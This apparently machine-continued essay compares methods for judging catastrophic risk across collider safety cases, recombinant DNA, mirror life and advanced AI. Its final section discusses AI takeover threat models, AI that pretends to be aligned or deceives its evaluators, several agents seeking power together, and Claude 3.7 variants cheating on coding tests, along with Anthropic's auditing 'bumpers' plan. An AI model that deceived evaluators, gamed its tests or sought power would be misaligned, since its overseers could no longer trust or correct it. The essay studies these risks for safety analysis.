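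The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain an error. In 1999 physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. They put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

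These error rates are rough guides at best, because medical papers and drug charts differ from theoretical physics and most errors would not turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. About 11 percent of the statistical results surveyed in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, but largely through rounding and copying mistakes. Only errors large enough to overturn the conclusion should count towards P(not A). Castle Bravo is better evidence because its designers were experts who knew the stakes and still made an error that changed the result, though one example cannot give a rate.

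Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. Bravo's designers had an inadequate model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because it left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed either error.

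### Independent arguments and natural precedents

A second argument can protect against an error in the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when both are flawed, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion. As with the pumps at a reactor, this calculation doesn't hold if the arguments share a weakness. For example, two teams that rely on the same mistaken theory may reach the same wrong answer.

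The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. In 2008, Mangano and another physicist, Steven Giddings, published an analysis of whether black holes made in the collider could destroy the Earth. They argued first that, according to several theories, such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If those theories were wrong, black holes that lasted would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, would then already have produced charged black holes that became trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If that reasoning also failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers still observe.

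The second and third arguments rest on natural collisions. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. Such precedents are valuable because nobody has to list every possible mechanism, but the natural collisions must resemble the artificial ones. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products keep moving at great speed, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave slow-moving products that have more time to interact with the matter around them. Physicists had to modify the argument to account for this difference.

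Ord and colleagues thought the Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis was commendably thorough but should not be treated as final. Suppose people would accept a risk equivalent to at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They saw no substantive argument that it was that low. They recommended that others repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tried to show a danger. The collider has since run for years without harm.

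### Survival as evidence

The cosmic-ray argument had another problem. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival might be weak evidence of how often such disasters happen, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. By then the New York collider had been running for five years, and its safety case did not account for this. Tegmark and Bostrom's new estimate did, and it put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

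Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make the general argument that estimates based on past frequencies will systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out observers, because nobody is left to observe the histories in which everyone died.

In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Take 1,000 such planets. After one period, 500 have had no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the 500 that have had one. Of the 550 planets that still have life, 50 have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. Observers who used that figure as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption killed everyone, surviving observers would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

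In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this leaves out part of the evidence. He accepts that survivors of frequent eruptions will see unusually few of them. But if eruptions were frequent, life would probably not have survived so long, so survival is evidence that they are rare. In his analysis the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a good guide to the true frequency.

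Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares two possible eruption rates, again assuming a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption.

| | True rate 1 in 2 | True rate 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

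The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the true rate is high as if it is low. But the first row favours the low rate by about 280 to 1, so the combined evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1. This is the same ratio we would get if eruptions could not kill anyone.

Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger from eruptions on Earth, to show that the observers' own survival does not change this. The Martian studies the Earth's record and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth with the same record and the same knowledge of how eruptions work has evidence for the same conclusion, even though he could not have lived to see a different outcome.

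One step in the argument is disputed, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance. Thomas thinks people should simply match their beliefs to the known chances, as they would with a coin. This seems right for cases like the volcano, where the observers know how the process works and can examine a long record.

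The dispute can matter less than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 percent confidence that natural disasters of the kind they studied happen at most once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas uses their model but counts survival as evidence, and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

If he is right, the more than 500 atmospheric nuclear tests that did not ignite the air count as evidence, even though nobody could have reported an ignition. Even if they were independent trials, by the rule of three they would rule out only chances above about 0.6 percent per test. They are not independent, because a bomb of a given size either can ignite the air or cannot, and repeating the test reveals little about a larger one. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 was therefore stronger evidence than many smaller ones. Before Trinity there had been no tests, so the physicists had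 to rely on their calculations.

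## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: caution first, then small tests

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could not test that danger on a small scale, so they relied on calculations. In the 1970s, biologists worried that an experiment might start an epidemic. They had no equations to predict how a new bacterium would behave in a human gut, but they could split the danger into parts and test most of them safely.

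### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common bacterium of the human intestine. According to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), it would have been the first experiment of its kind. Berg cancelled it after some colleagues asked what would happen if the genes could cause tumours in people and a laboratory worker became infected.

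The worry spread to other experiments, and in July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous until they understood the risks better. Scientists voluntarily complied. In February 1975, participants at a four-day international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed to extend the pause on the riskiest experiments and to do all the others under safety guidelines.

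The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funded the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. It banned six types of experiment, including any that grew more than ten litres of altered organisms or released them outdoors, and graded the rest by possible hazard. Those graded most hazardous needed both physical containment, such as airlocks, decontaminated air and shower rooms, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most scientists worked with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

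Public alarm peaked after the rules came out. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the opposition to a new laboratory at Harvard and warned of an incurable disease or "even a monster". In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor. One would have created a national commission with power to license laboratories and fine offenders.

### Testing the fear in parts

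For an epidemic to start, altered bacteria had to escape, survive, spread and do harm. Researchers could look at these steps separately.

| Question | Evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can K-12 live in the human gut? | Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria | All the bacteria died within days | Antibiotics, diet or starvation might help them survive |
| Do laboratory workers pick it up? | Stool samples from 64 workers over two years | Nobody carried it | 64 people are too few to rule out rare cases |
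| Would an infected worker pass it on? | Records of almost 4,000 laboratory infections | Two involved any *E. coli*, and neither spread | Infections outside the gut need fewer bacteria |
| Can bacteria carrying a virus's DNA cause disease? | Mice received 13 different combinations | One caused illness, less often than the virus itself | The illness had taken a route that did not exist before |

In the mouse experiment, researchers set out to create something dangerous. Most scientists found the result reassuring because the altered bacteria were safer to handle than the virus. A few critics pointed to the one combination that caused illness. In a related experiment, hamsters developed no tumours under normal conditions but did under less likely ones. Scientists were divided over this result in the same way.

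Analysts also worked through a worst case, choosing the most dangerous assumption at each step, as the physicists had when they calculated the risk of ignition. They supposed that bacteria engineered to make insulin had escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's intestine and produced as much insulin as they could. Even then the insulin would have had little or no effect.

None of these tests alone could have proved the research safe. By the rule of three, finding the bacterium in none of 64 workers rules out only a chance above about 5 percent that a worker would pick it up over two years. But an epidemic required every step to happen, and if the steps were independent, that would be far less likely than any one of them. The steps might not be independent, because a gene that made a bacterium more harmful could also help it survive. This is partly why it mattered that the mouse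 experiment tested for harm directly.

The NIH relaxed its rules as results came in. In 1978 it lowered the biological containment required for work with K-12 to the minimum, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work from the rules. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment.

### Morone and Woodhouse's explanation

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled five kinds of risk. They had expected to find that regulators had botched the job, and were surprised by how sensible many of the methods were. They identified five strategies:

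- protect against the worst outcome, for example by containing it;
- err on the side of caution while the size of the danger is unknown;
- test the worst fears early, without waiting for experience to reveal them;
- learn from whatever still goes wrong;
- set priorities, since nobody can study every risk at once.

Regulators tighten or loosen the initial precautions as they learn more. The NIH came closest to using the whole system. It contained the experiments first, so that an error would probably be survivable, and could then proceed by trial and error. It also set priorities sensibly by studying the most serious fears and the most widely used bacterium.

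The regulators of nuclear reactors had begun in much the same way, relying on a strong building to contain any accident. Then reactors grew so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, and the regulators had to concentrate on preventing accidents. Their rules became stricter over time while the NIH's became looser. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this to differences between the technologies:

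| | Can people contain the worst outcome? | Can they test it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Largely | Yes, including some worst cases |
| Large nuclear reactors | Not reliably | Only in part |
| Toxic chemicals | No, because people use them everywhere | In part, mostly on animals |
| Damage to the ozone layer or climate | No | Not realistically |

Being able to test also affected the politics. Once experiments showed that K-12 was very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, anyone who still predicted an epidemic had to produce new evidence. In the reactor debate, neither side could prove its estimates, so people tended to judge by how much they trusted the government or the industry.

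### Was the danger real, and who decided?

The recombinant DNA case shows that regulators can start with strict rules and give them up when the evidence improves, which many critics of precaution doubt. By 1988 scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. That record is not evidence that Morone and Woodhouse's system prevents catastrophes, because if the danger was never real, the research would have been just as safe without the rules.

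What people could have known in 1974 also matters. Some scientists said from the start that the experiments were safe, and they were largely right. But most did not know, and the feeding tests and the mouse experiment gave them better reasons to agree than the first group had.

Critics of the scientists gave a less flattering explanation, that researchers had voiced their doubts freely until Congress threatened to regulate them and had then closed ranks. The NIH also both funded and regulated the research, so grant applicants had a reason to play down the risks. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part, but answer that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role and reactor experts still argued in public. Scientists can also advance their careers by proving the majority wrong.

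A related complaint is that the scientists avoided the harder questions. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement easier, because feeding tests can show whether a bacterium survives, but no experiment can settle whether people should alter their children's genes. It also meant the agreement settled only the questions biologists were qualified to answer. Morone and Woodhouse also limited their account to physical risks and expected the ethical debates to come later.

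### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror organism would consist entirely of such molecules. Existing life could not evolve into one because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once, so a mirror organism will exist only if somebody builds it.

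In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They argued that these bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, though they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

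The signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the genome scientist Craig Venter, as well as immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious, so they are unlikely to have issued the warning out of self-interest.

They asked that nobody create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse to fund such work, and governments to consider new laws and controls on a few essential components. They did not want new limits on making mirror-image molecules for medicine or on most research into synthetic cells.

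Building a mirror bacterium would take large investments and is probably at least a decade away. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the threat distant, and avoidable if people know about it. In Collingridge's terms, control is about as easy now as it will ever be, because no company or patient depends on mirror bacteria, but little is known about their effects.

In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, scientists met there again and discussed mirror life among other subjects. Later that year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but the recommendation does not bind any government. Much of the dissent is about how far short of a living cell research should stop. Some chemists object to limits on tools they want for making drugs when a mirror cell is still so remote.

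### Why a small test is harder

The NIH could allow recombinant DNA experiments because containment made a mistake survivable. Adamala and colleagues think containment would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Even high-security laboratories have accidents, and bacteria designed to be feeble could evolve to become hardier. And if an experiment were perfectly contained, someone else could still copy it without the safeguards.

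Finding no harm in a test would also prove less for a mirror bacterium than it did for K-12. Geneticists had used that strain for more than thirty years, and the main question was whether a small addition to its DNA, usually 1 percent or less, would make it dangerous. Nobody would have any experience working with a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria might also harm many species in many environments, so if a few laboratory animals stayed healthy, researchers would still know little about other species or conditions outside the laboratory.

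Researchers can test some of the steps without making an organism. A mirror-image protein cannot reproduce, so a laboratory can study how immune cells respond to it without risking its spread. Such experiments have already shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. NuScale similarly tested reactor cooling with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. But an immune system might respond differently to a whole mirror bacterium growing in the body, and testing that directly would require building one.

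Gene drives are an intermediate case. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies recommended research in phases, from the first plan to monitoring after a release, with criteria set in advance for moving to each phase. Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues, in *Technology Governance*, describe this as a route with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades". They argue that precaution demands an impossible proof of safety only if any uncertainty is enough to stop the work.

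Researchers can learn from several phases of work on a gene drive before they release anything, but the useful checkpoints for mirror life all come before anyone has built a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues see no later phase in which failure would be safe.

### How often are early warnings false?

Wildavsky objected that people can always imagine another danger, so it matters how often such warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the suspected risk did not exist. They looked for evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then from national agencies, and then in scientific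 journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were food irradiation, a feared return of a corn disease in 1971 and a swine flu vaccination programme in 1976. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

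Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Only 64 of the cases are real, false or undecided. Between 6 and 56 percent of these were false alarms, depending on how many of the undecided risks turn out to be real. The review also leaves out false warnings that regulators rightly ignored, such as the one about the MMR vaccine, so it measures regulators' mistakes rather than how often warnings are wrong.

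The way the cases were chosen is another problem. Most of the 88 came from a few books by critics of regulation. These critics were looking for false alarms, yet many of their examples were real risks. But some critics included global warming and second-hand smoke, which suggests that their lists are a poor guide to regulation in general. The 88 also omit candidates such as the NIH rules of 1976, which arguably fit the definition. A better study would start from all precautionary decisions, or a random sample of them.

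The classification is also disputed. The chapter builds on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied that the article used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the full list so others could check it.

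According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had identified. Warnings from scientists working in the ordinary way at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. That favours the warning about mirror life, but the 1974 letter about recombinant DNA also came from such scientists.

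### What a false alarm can cost

The swine flu programme is the best-measured case. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country before the next winter. The flu did not return. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. They had reports of 107 cases, six fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

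Hansen and Tickner report that the federal government spent over $100 million on the vaccinations and that state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about another $100 million. The total, about $225 million, was small compared with the $3.9 billion that the 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States, where it also killed about 33,000 people. Counting only money, the programme was worth its cost if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6 percent and the vaccine would have prevented all the losses. If the vaccine would have prevented half of them, the chance had to be above about 12 percent.

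So the decision to prepare was reasonable, and Hansen and Tickner do not think it was obviously wrong even in hindsight. The weakness was in how the government carried it out. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the programme's leaders rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. Instead, they gave a new vaccine to 40 million people within a few months, which made the precaution itself a very large trial.

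The harm from delaying food irradiation, which kills bacteria, was less visible. American regulators approved no new uses for nearly twenty years from the late 1960s. The Department of Agriculture later estimated that irradiating 10 percent of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illnesses, so the delay probably cost less than this figure suggests.

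No comparable estimate exists for mirror life. Adamala and colleagues expect that little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the useful mirror-image molecules in other ways. If they are right, a ban on the organism would do little harm even if the danger proved imaginary. Limits on the chemistry could do much more harm, because they might delay new medicines.

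## Advanced AI: the argument about an attempt that cannot be repeated

The NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because scientists had tested the danger in ways they could survive. Some dangers may not allow such a test. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody could learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything had gone wrong. He also warned against relying on institutions and habits that developed through experience with smaller risks. His list of existential risks included a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

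### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known version of this argument about AI. It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers and users intend. In 2022 he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", and in 2026 he defended the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The argument has four steps:

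1. Someone will eventually build AI that could kill or disempower humanity if it tried.
2. If it did, nobody would be in a position to try again.
3. Until then, all the evidence about alignment comes from AI that could not do this.
4. That evidence may not hold for the more powerful AI.

If all four are right, developers need methods that work the first time on a system unlike any they have tested. Yudkowsky thinks people would work out alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but he worries about having to do it without retries.

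Few people who accept the first step dispute the second and third. Most of the disagreement is about whether the evidence would transfer. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because more capable AI may work differently inside and will also be in a different situation. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not defeat humanity, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

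This difficulty hardly arises with the other technologies, since an O-ring seals the same way whether or not engineers are watching it. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked readers of Yudkowsky's essay to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. Engineers would learn little about a crewed flight from more tests of that capsule, just as more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault that destroyed the Ariane 5.

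Yudkowsky claims that people may not learn enough beforehand, and that some mistake could be large enough to end the whole attempt. He does not claim that earlier experiments teach nothing or that researchers must solve alignment by pure theory, and he grants that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner if NASA had known less. He also does not claim that a superintelligence would win instantly or that every mistake would be fatal.

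He expects developers to respond with clever safeguards, such as a way to correct the AI later or several AIs that keep each other in check. He thinks these may help but do not make the attempt repeatable, because nobody could install better safeguards if these failed.

### What makes a try critical?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that the phrase "first critical try" can make a problem sound harder than it is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. Hardly anyone worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. People cannot, by definition, learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, but that alone is not evidence of how likely one is.

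Carlsmith also noted that "getting it right" may not depend on skill. Developers might be unsure whether a new AI is only pretending to be aligned, when in fact their training method never produces an AI that pretends. They would then be safe whatever they did, as the physicists at the Trinity test were safe from igniting the air, but it would still be reckless to go ahead without knowing.

Carlsmith suggests focusing on when an AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could take over the world if it tried. From then on, people's safety would depend on what the AI chose to do. He distinguishes four versions of this advantage, including a unilateral one held by a single agent. He treats copies of one AI as a single agent if they pursue the same goals, so a million such copies could have a unilateral advantage.

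| Kind of advantage | How humans could lose control | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep everyone else strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to take over together | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and stop agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Hardest to avoid, since blocking communication does not help |
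| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent any single agent from having such an advantage. Preventing a group from having one is harder, because the obvious defence against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligent AI. The more such defenders people rely on, the more power AI agents hold collectively. Agents might also turn on people at the same time without agreeing to, just as two reactor pumps that share a power supply can fail together. For example, a war could weaken everyone's defences at once, or one agent's visible attempt could encourage others.

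These distinctions make Yudkowsky's first step less certain, since society might remain able to stop any one AI. They also make the critical try harder to identify, because an AI's chance of a successful takeover could rise gradually from one model to the next. Developers might not know when it had become dangerous. Critics of Carlsmith's approach add that people could lose control bit by bit without any AI being able to seize power.

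A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked whether every extinction risk would count as a "one-shot" problem, which would make the label meaningless. Another answered that an attempt is critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent later ones. An asteroid heading for Earth limits the time for attempts, but a failed attempt need not rule out another. With ten years' warning, people might send one mission to deflect it, see it fail and send a better one. A superintelligence that went wrong could itself prevent a second attempt.

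Carlsmith's other main point is that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They usually manage it by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones. The argument therefore depends on whether such conditions exist for AI.

### How much would people learn beforehand?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often moved between claiming that people must succeed on the first critical try and claiming that they could learn nothing about alignment before it. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second because he expected experiments to teach people a great deal. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, thought the phrase "first critical try" made trial and error on weaker AI sound less important than it was. AI might start trying to deceive people before it was good at deception, which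 would give researchers a chance to study the problem.

Some readers of the 2026 essay thought these objections attacked a position Yudkowsky did not hold. In the discussion below it, one gave the example of a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that sales bring in money does not answer her question. Others replied that the objections had been a fair response to the harsher 2022 article.

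The argument about wording gave way to a narrower disagreement. Marks said he did expect critical tries. In his view, each level of capability brings some chance of a catastrophe nobody can recover from, but work with weaker AI can substantially reduce that chance. Such work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and using weaker AI to do safety research. He said how much it helps depends on how much time people have and how closely the weaker AI resembles the stronger. Another commenter agreed that the dispute was about how much carries over from weaker AI to stronger AI, and said the essay contained no argument that could settle it.

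That criticism seems right. Yudkowsky says the step from today's AI to superintelligence is obviously larger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, and that developers understand AI much less than NASA understood space. These are good reasons to expect poor transfer, but they do not show how poor it will be. His confidence that alignment will fail comes mostly from separate arguments about how hard it is to give an AI particular goals.

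Some optimists think the step need not be so large, because methods that work on one model only have to work on the next, slightly stronger one, and developers can fix them each time. A commenter who shares Yudkowsky's concern replied that testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not have made the full-sized bomb safer if the atmosphere ignited only above some threshold. Small steps help if some sign of the danger appears before it becomes fatal, as Marks expects with deception.

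The commenter from the AI Futures Project suggested separating the two words. A try is more of a "first" the less it resembles earlier ones, and it is "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. If there were only one such try, and the only other problem were the usual overoptimism, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. But he expects several, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. With two independent tries, each with a one in three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is

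1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56 percent.

With three, it is about 70 percent. He puts the chance of failure at 80 to 90 percent if the companies continue to race each other, because racing would leave them little time for tests and little reason to stop. These figures are personal guesses, but his distinction suggests two ways to reduce the risk. Realistic tests would make the dangerous attempt less like a first try, and monitoring and backup defences would make it less critical.

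### Probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line as an analogy, along with the losses of the Mars probes Viking 1 and Mars Observer. France began building this line of forts in 1929 to stop another German invasion, and it would have worked well in the First World War. The line had gaps, partly because French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the forested Ardennes, which would have given them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French had planned for, and France fell.

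France had many chances to learn from small defeats, but it could not lose the war and then build better forts. Its experience was also part of the problem, because its generals had drawn confident lessons from the previous war and some of those lessons no longer applied.

But Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. A commenter on the essay concluded that having a single attempt does not by itself make failure likely, because the difficulty of the task and how much the real event differs from the tests also matter. Another added that a single round brings the odds closer to even than a longer contest does. A side that wins 60 percent of single rounds would win a best of five about 68 percent of the time. An AI that tried to take over might also get only one attempt, because people could shut it down if they caught it. That limit helps people only while they have a fair chance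 of catching it.

In one respect the Maginot Line is a better analogy for AI than a space probe, because the Germans could study the forts and go around them, while a probe has no opponent looking for its weaknesses. But Yudkowsky chose all three examples because they failed, so they show how such projects can go wrong but not how often they do. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars succeeded, and the lander, Viking 1, far outlasted its planned mission.

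A commenter who used to be an aerospace engineer gave rough failure rates for CubeSats, small satellites that are often university projects. Through about 2009, around half never made contact after launch or failed within days. The share later fell to about a fifth, partly because builders could buy parts whose designs had already flown. Inexperienced teams evidently fail often on a first attempt, though many succeed at this fairly easy task.

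AI developers can also copy a model, run it thousands of times in simulated situations and go back to an earlier stage of its training. NASA could do none of this with a probe on its way to Mars. How much this helps depends, again, on whether the model behaves the same way in real situations as in simulated ones.

### Other ways for iteration to fail

Trial and error could also fail without a single decisive moment. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people will probably survive if trial and error is enough for alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it is not. His argument is about what to work on, not how likely those cases are. A sudden jump in capability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive were already well-known examples. Wentworth thought more ordinary problems would be at least as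 hard to avoid.

Developers may hide a problem while trying to fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. They make the programs fail silently, and customers are no better off. He thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers train an AI towards the answers that people rate highly. The training removes faults that raters notice, but may also favour behaviour whose faults they miss. The DC-10's cargo door had a similar defect, because forcing the handle could turn off the warning light while the latches were still open.

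People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator as a power source would not lead anyone to ask. Asking a second AI for advice may not help either. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another says it gives visions of distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous.

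Other harms take too long to appear in testing. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test would not have revealed what it did to people. The public in effect tested it through decades of use. By then the whole transport system had been built around it, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma.

Wentworth's last example comes from Christiano. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check whether he does. It cannot learn in the same way whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. An AI trained to raise reported satisfaction or lower reported crime might do so by changing the reports. Christiano feared that people could gradually lose control of society this way while every measurement looked good.

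One objection is that organisations have always hidden problems, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humanity survived mostly because twentieth-century technology could not kill everyone. His claim about human feedback was also a prediction, and developers can check AI in ways that do not rely on people liking its answers.

### Anthropic's "bumpers"

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, is a plan for finding and correcting misaligned AI by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan applies to "early AGI", AI about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

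Developers start with a model trained on large amounts of data and train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. Along the way they audit it by examining its internal processing, reading its written reasoning and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model when the warning signs stop, and then keep monitoring it.

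The plan relies on the predictions that the warnings will stop after a reasonably small number of rounds and that a model that no longer sets any off is very likely aligned. No single method needs to be reliable. Anthropic thinks half a dozen good ones would be enough, because a misaligned model at this level would struggle to evade them all at once. The company had already used the approach on a small scale. Tests showed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks to score higher, and the company partly fixed this by changing the training.

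Anthropic admits that using the same tests repeatedly weakens them. If developers keep changing a model until it passes, they may end up with one that is only good at passing them. Anthropic thinks developers might safely go through thousands of rounds of testing and changes if their tests are excellent and varied, but a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three tests and bad luck.

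How much a pass proves also depends on how often training produces an aligned model in the first place. Suppose each of six tests catches 60 percent of misaligned models, the tests fail independently, and aligned models always pass. A misaligned model then gets past all six with probability 0.4⁶, about 0.4 percent. If developers keep making new models until one passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

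(1 − a)m ÷ [a + (1 − a)m],

where a is the chance that any one attempt produces an aligned model and m is the chance that a misaligned one passes.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned | The same, if 5% of misaligned models can evade all six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 29% | 84% |

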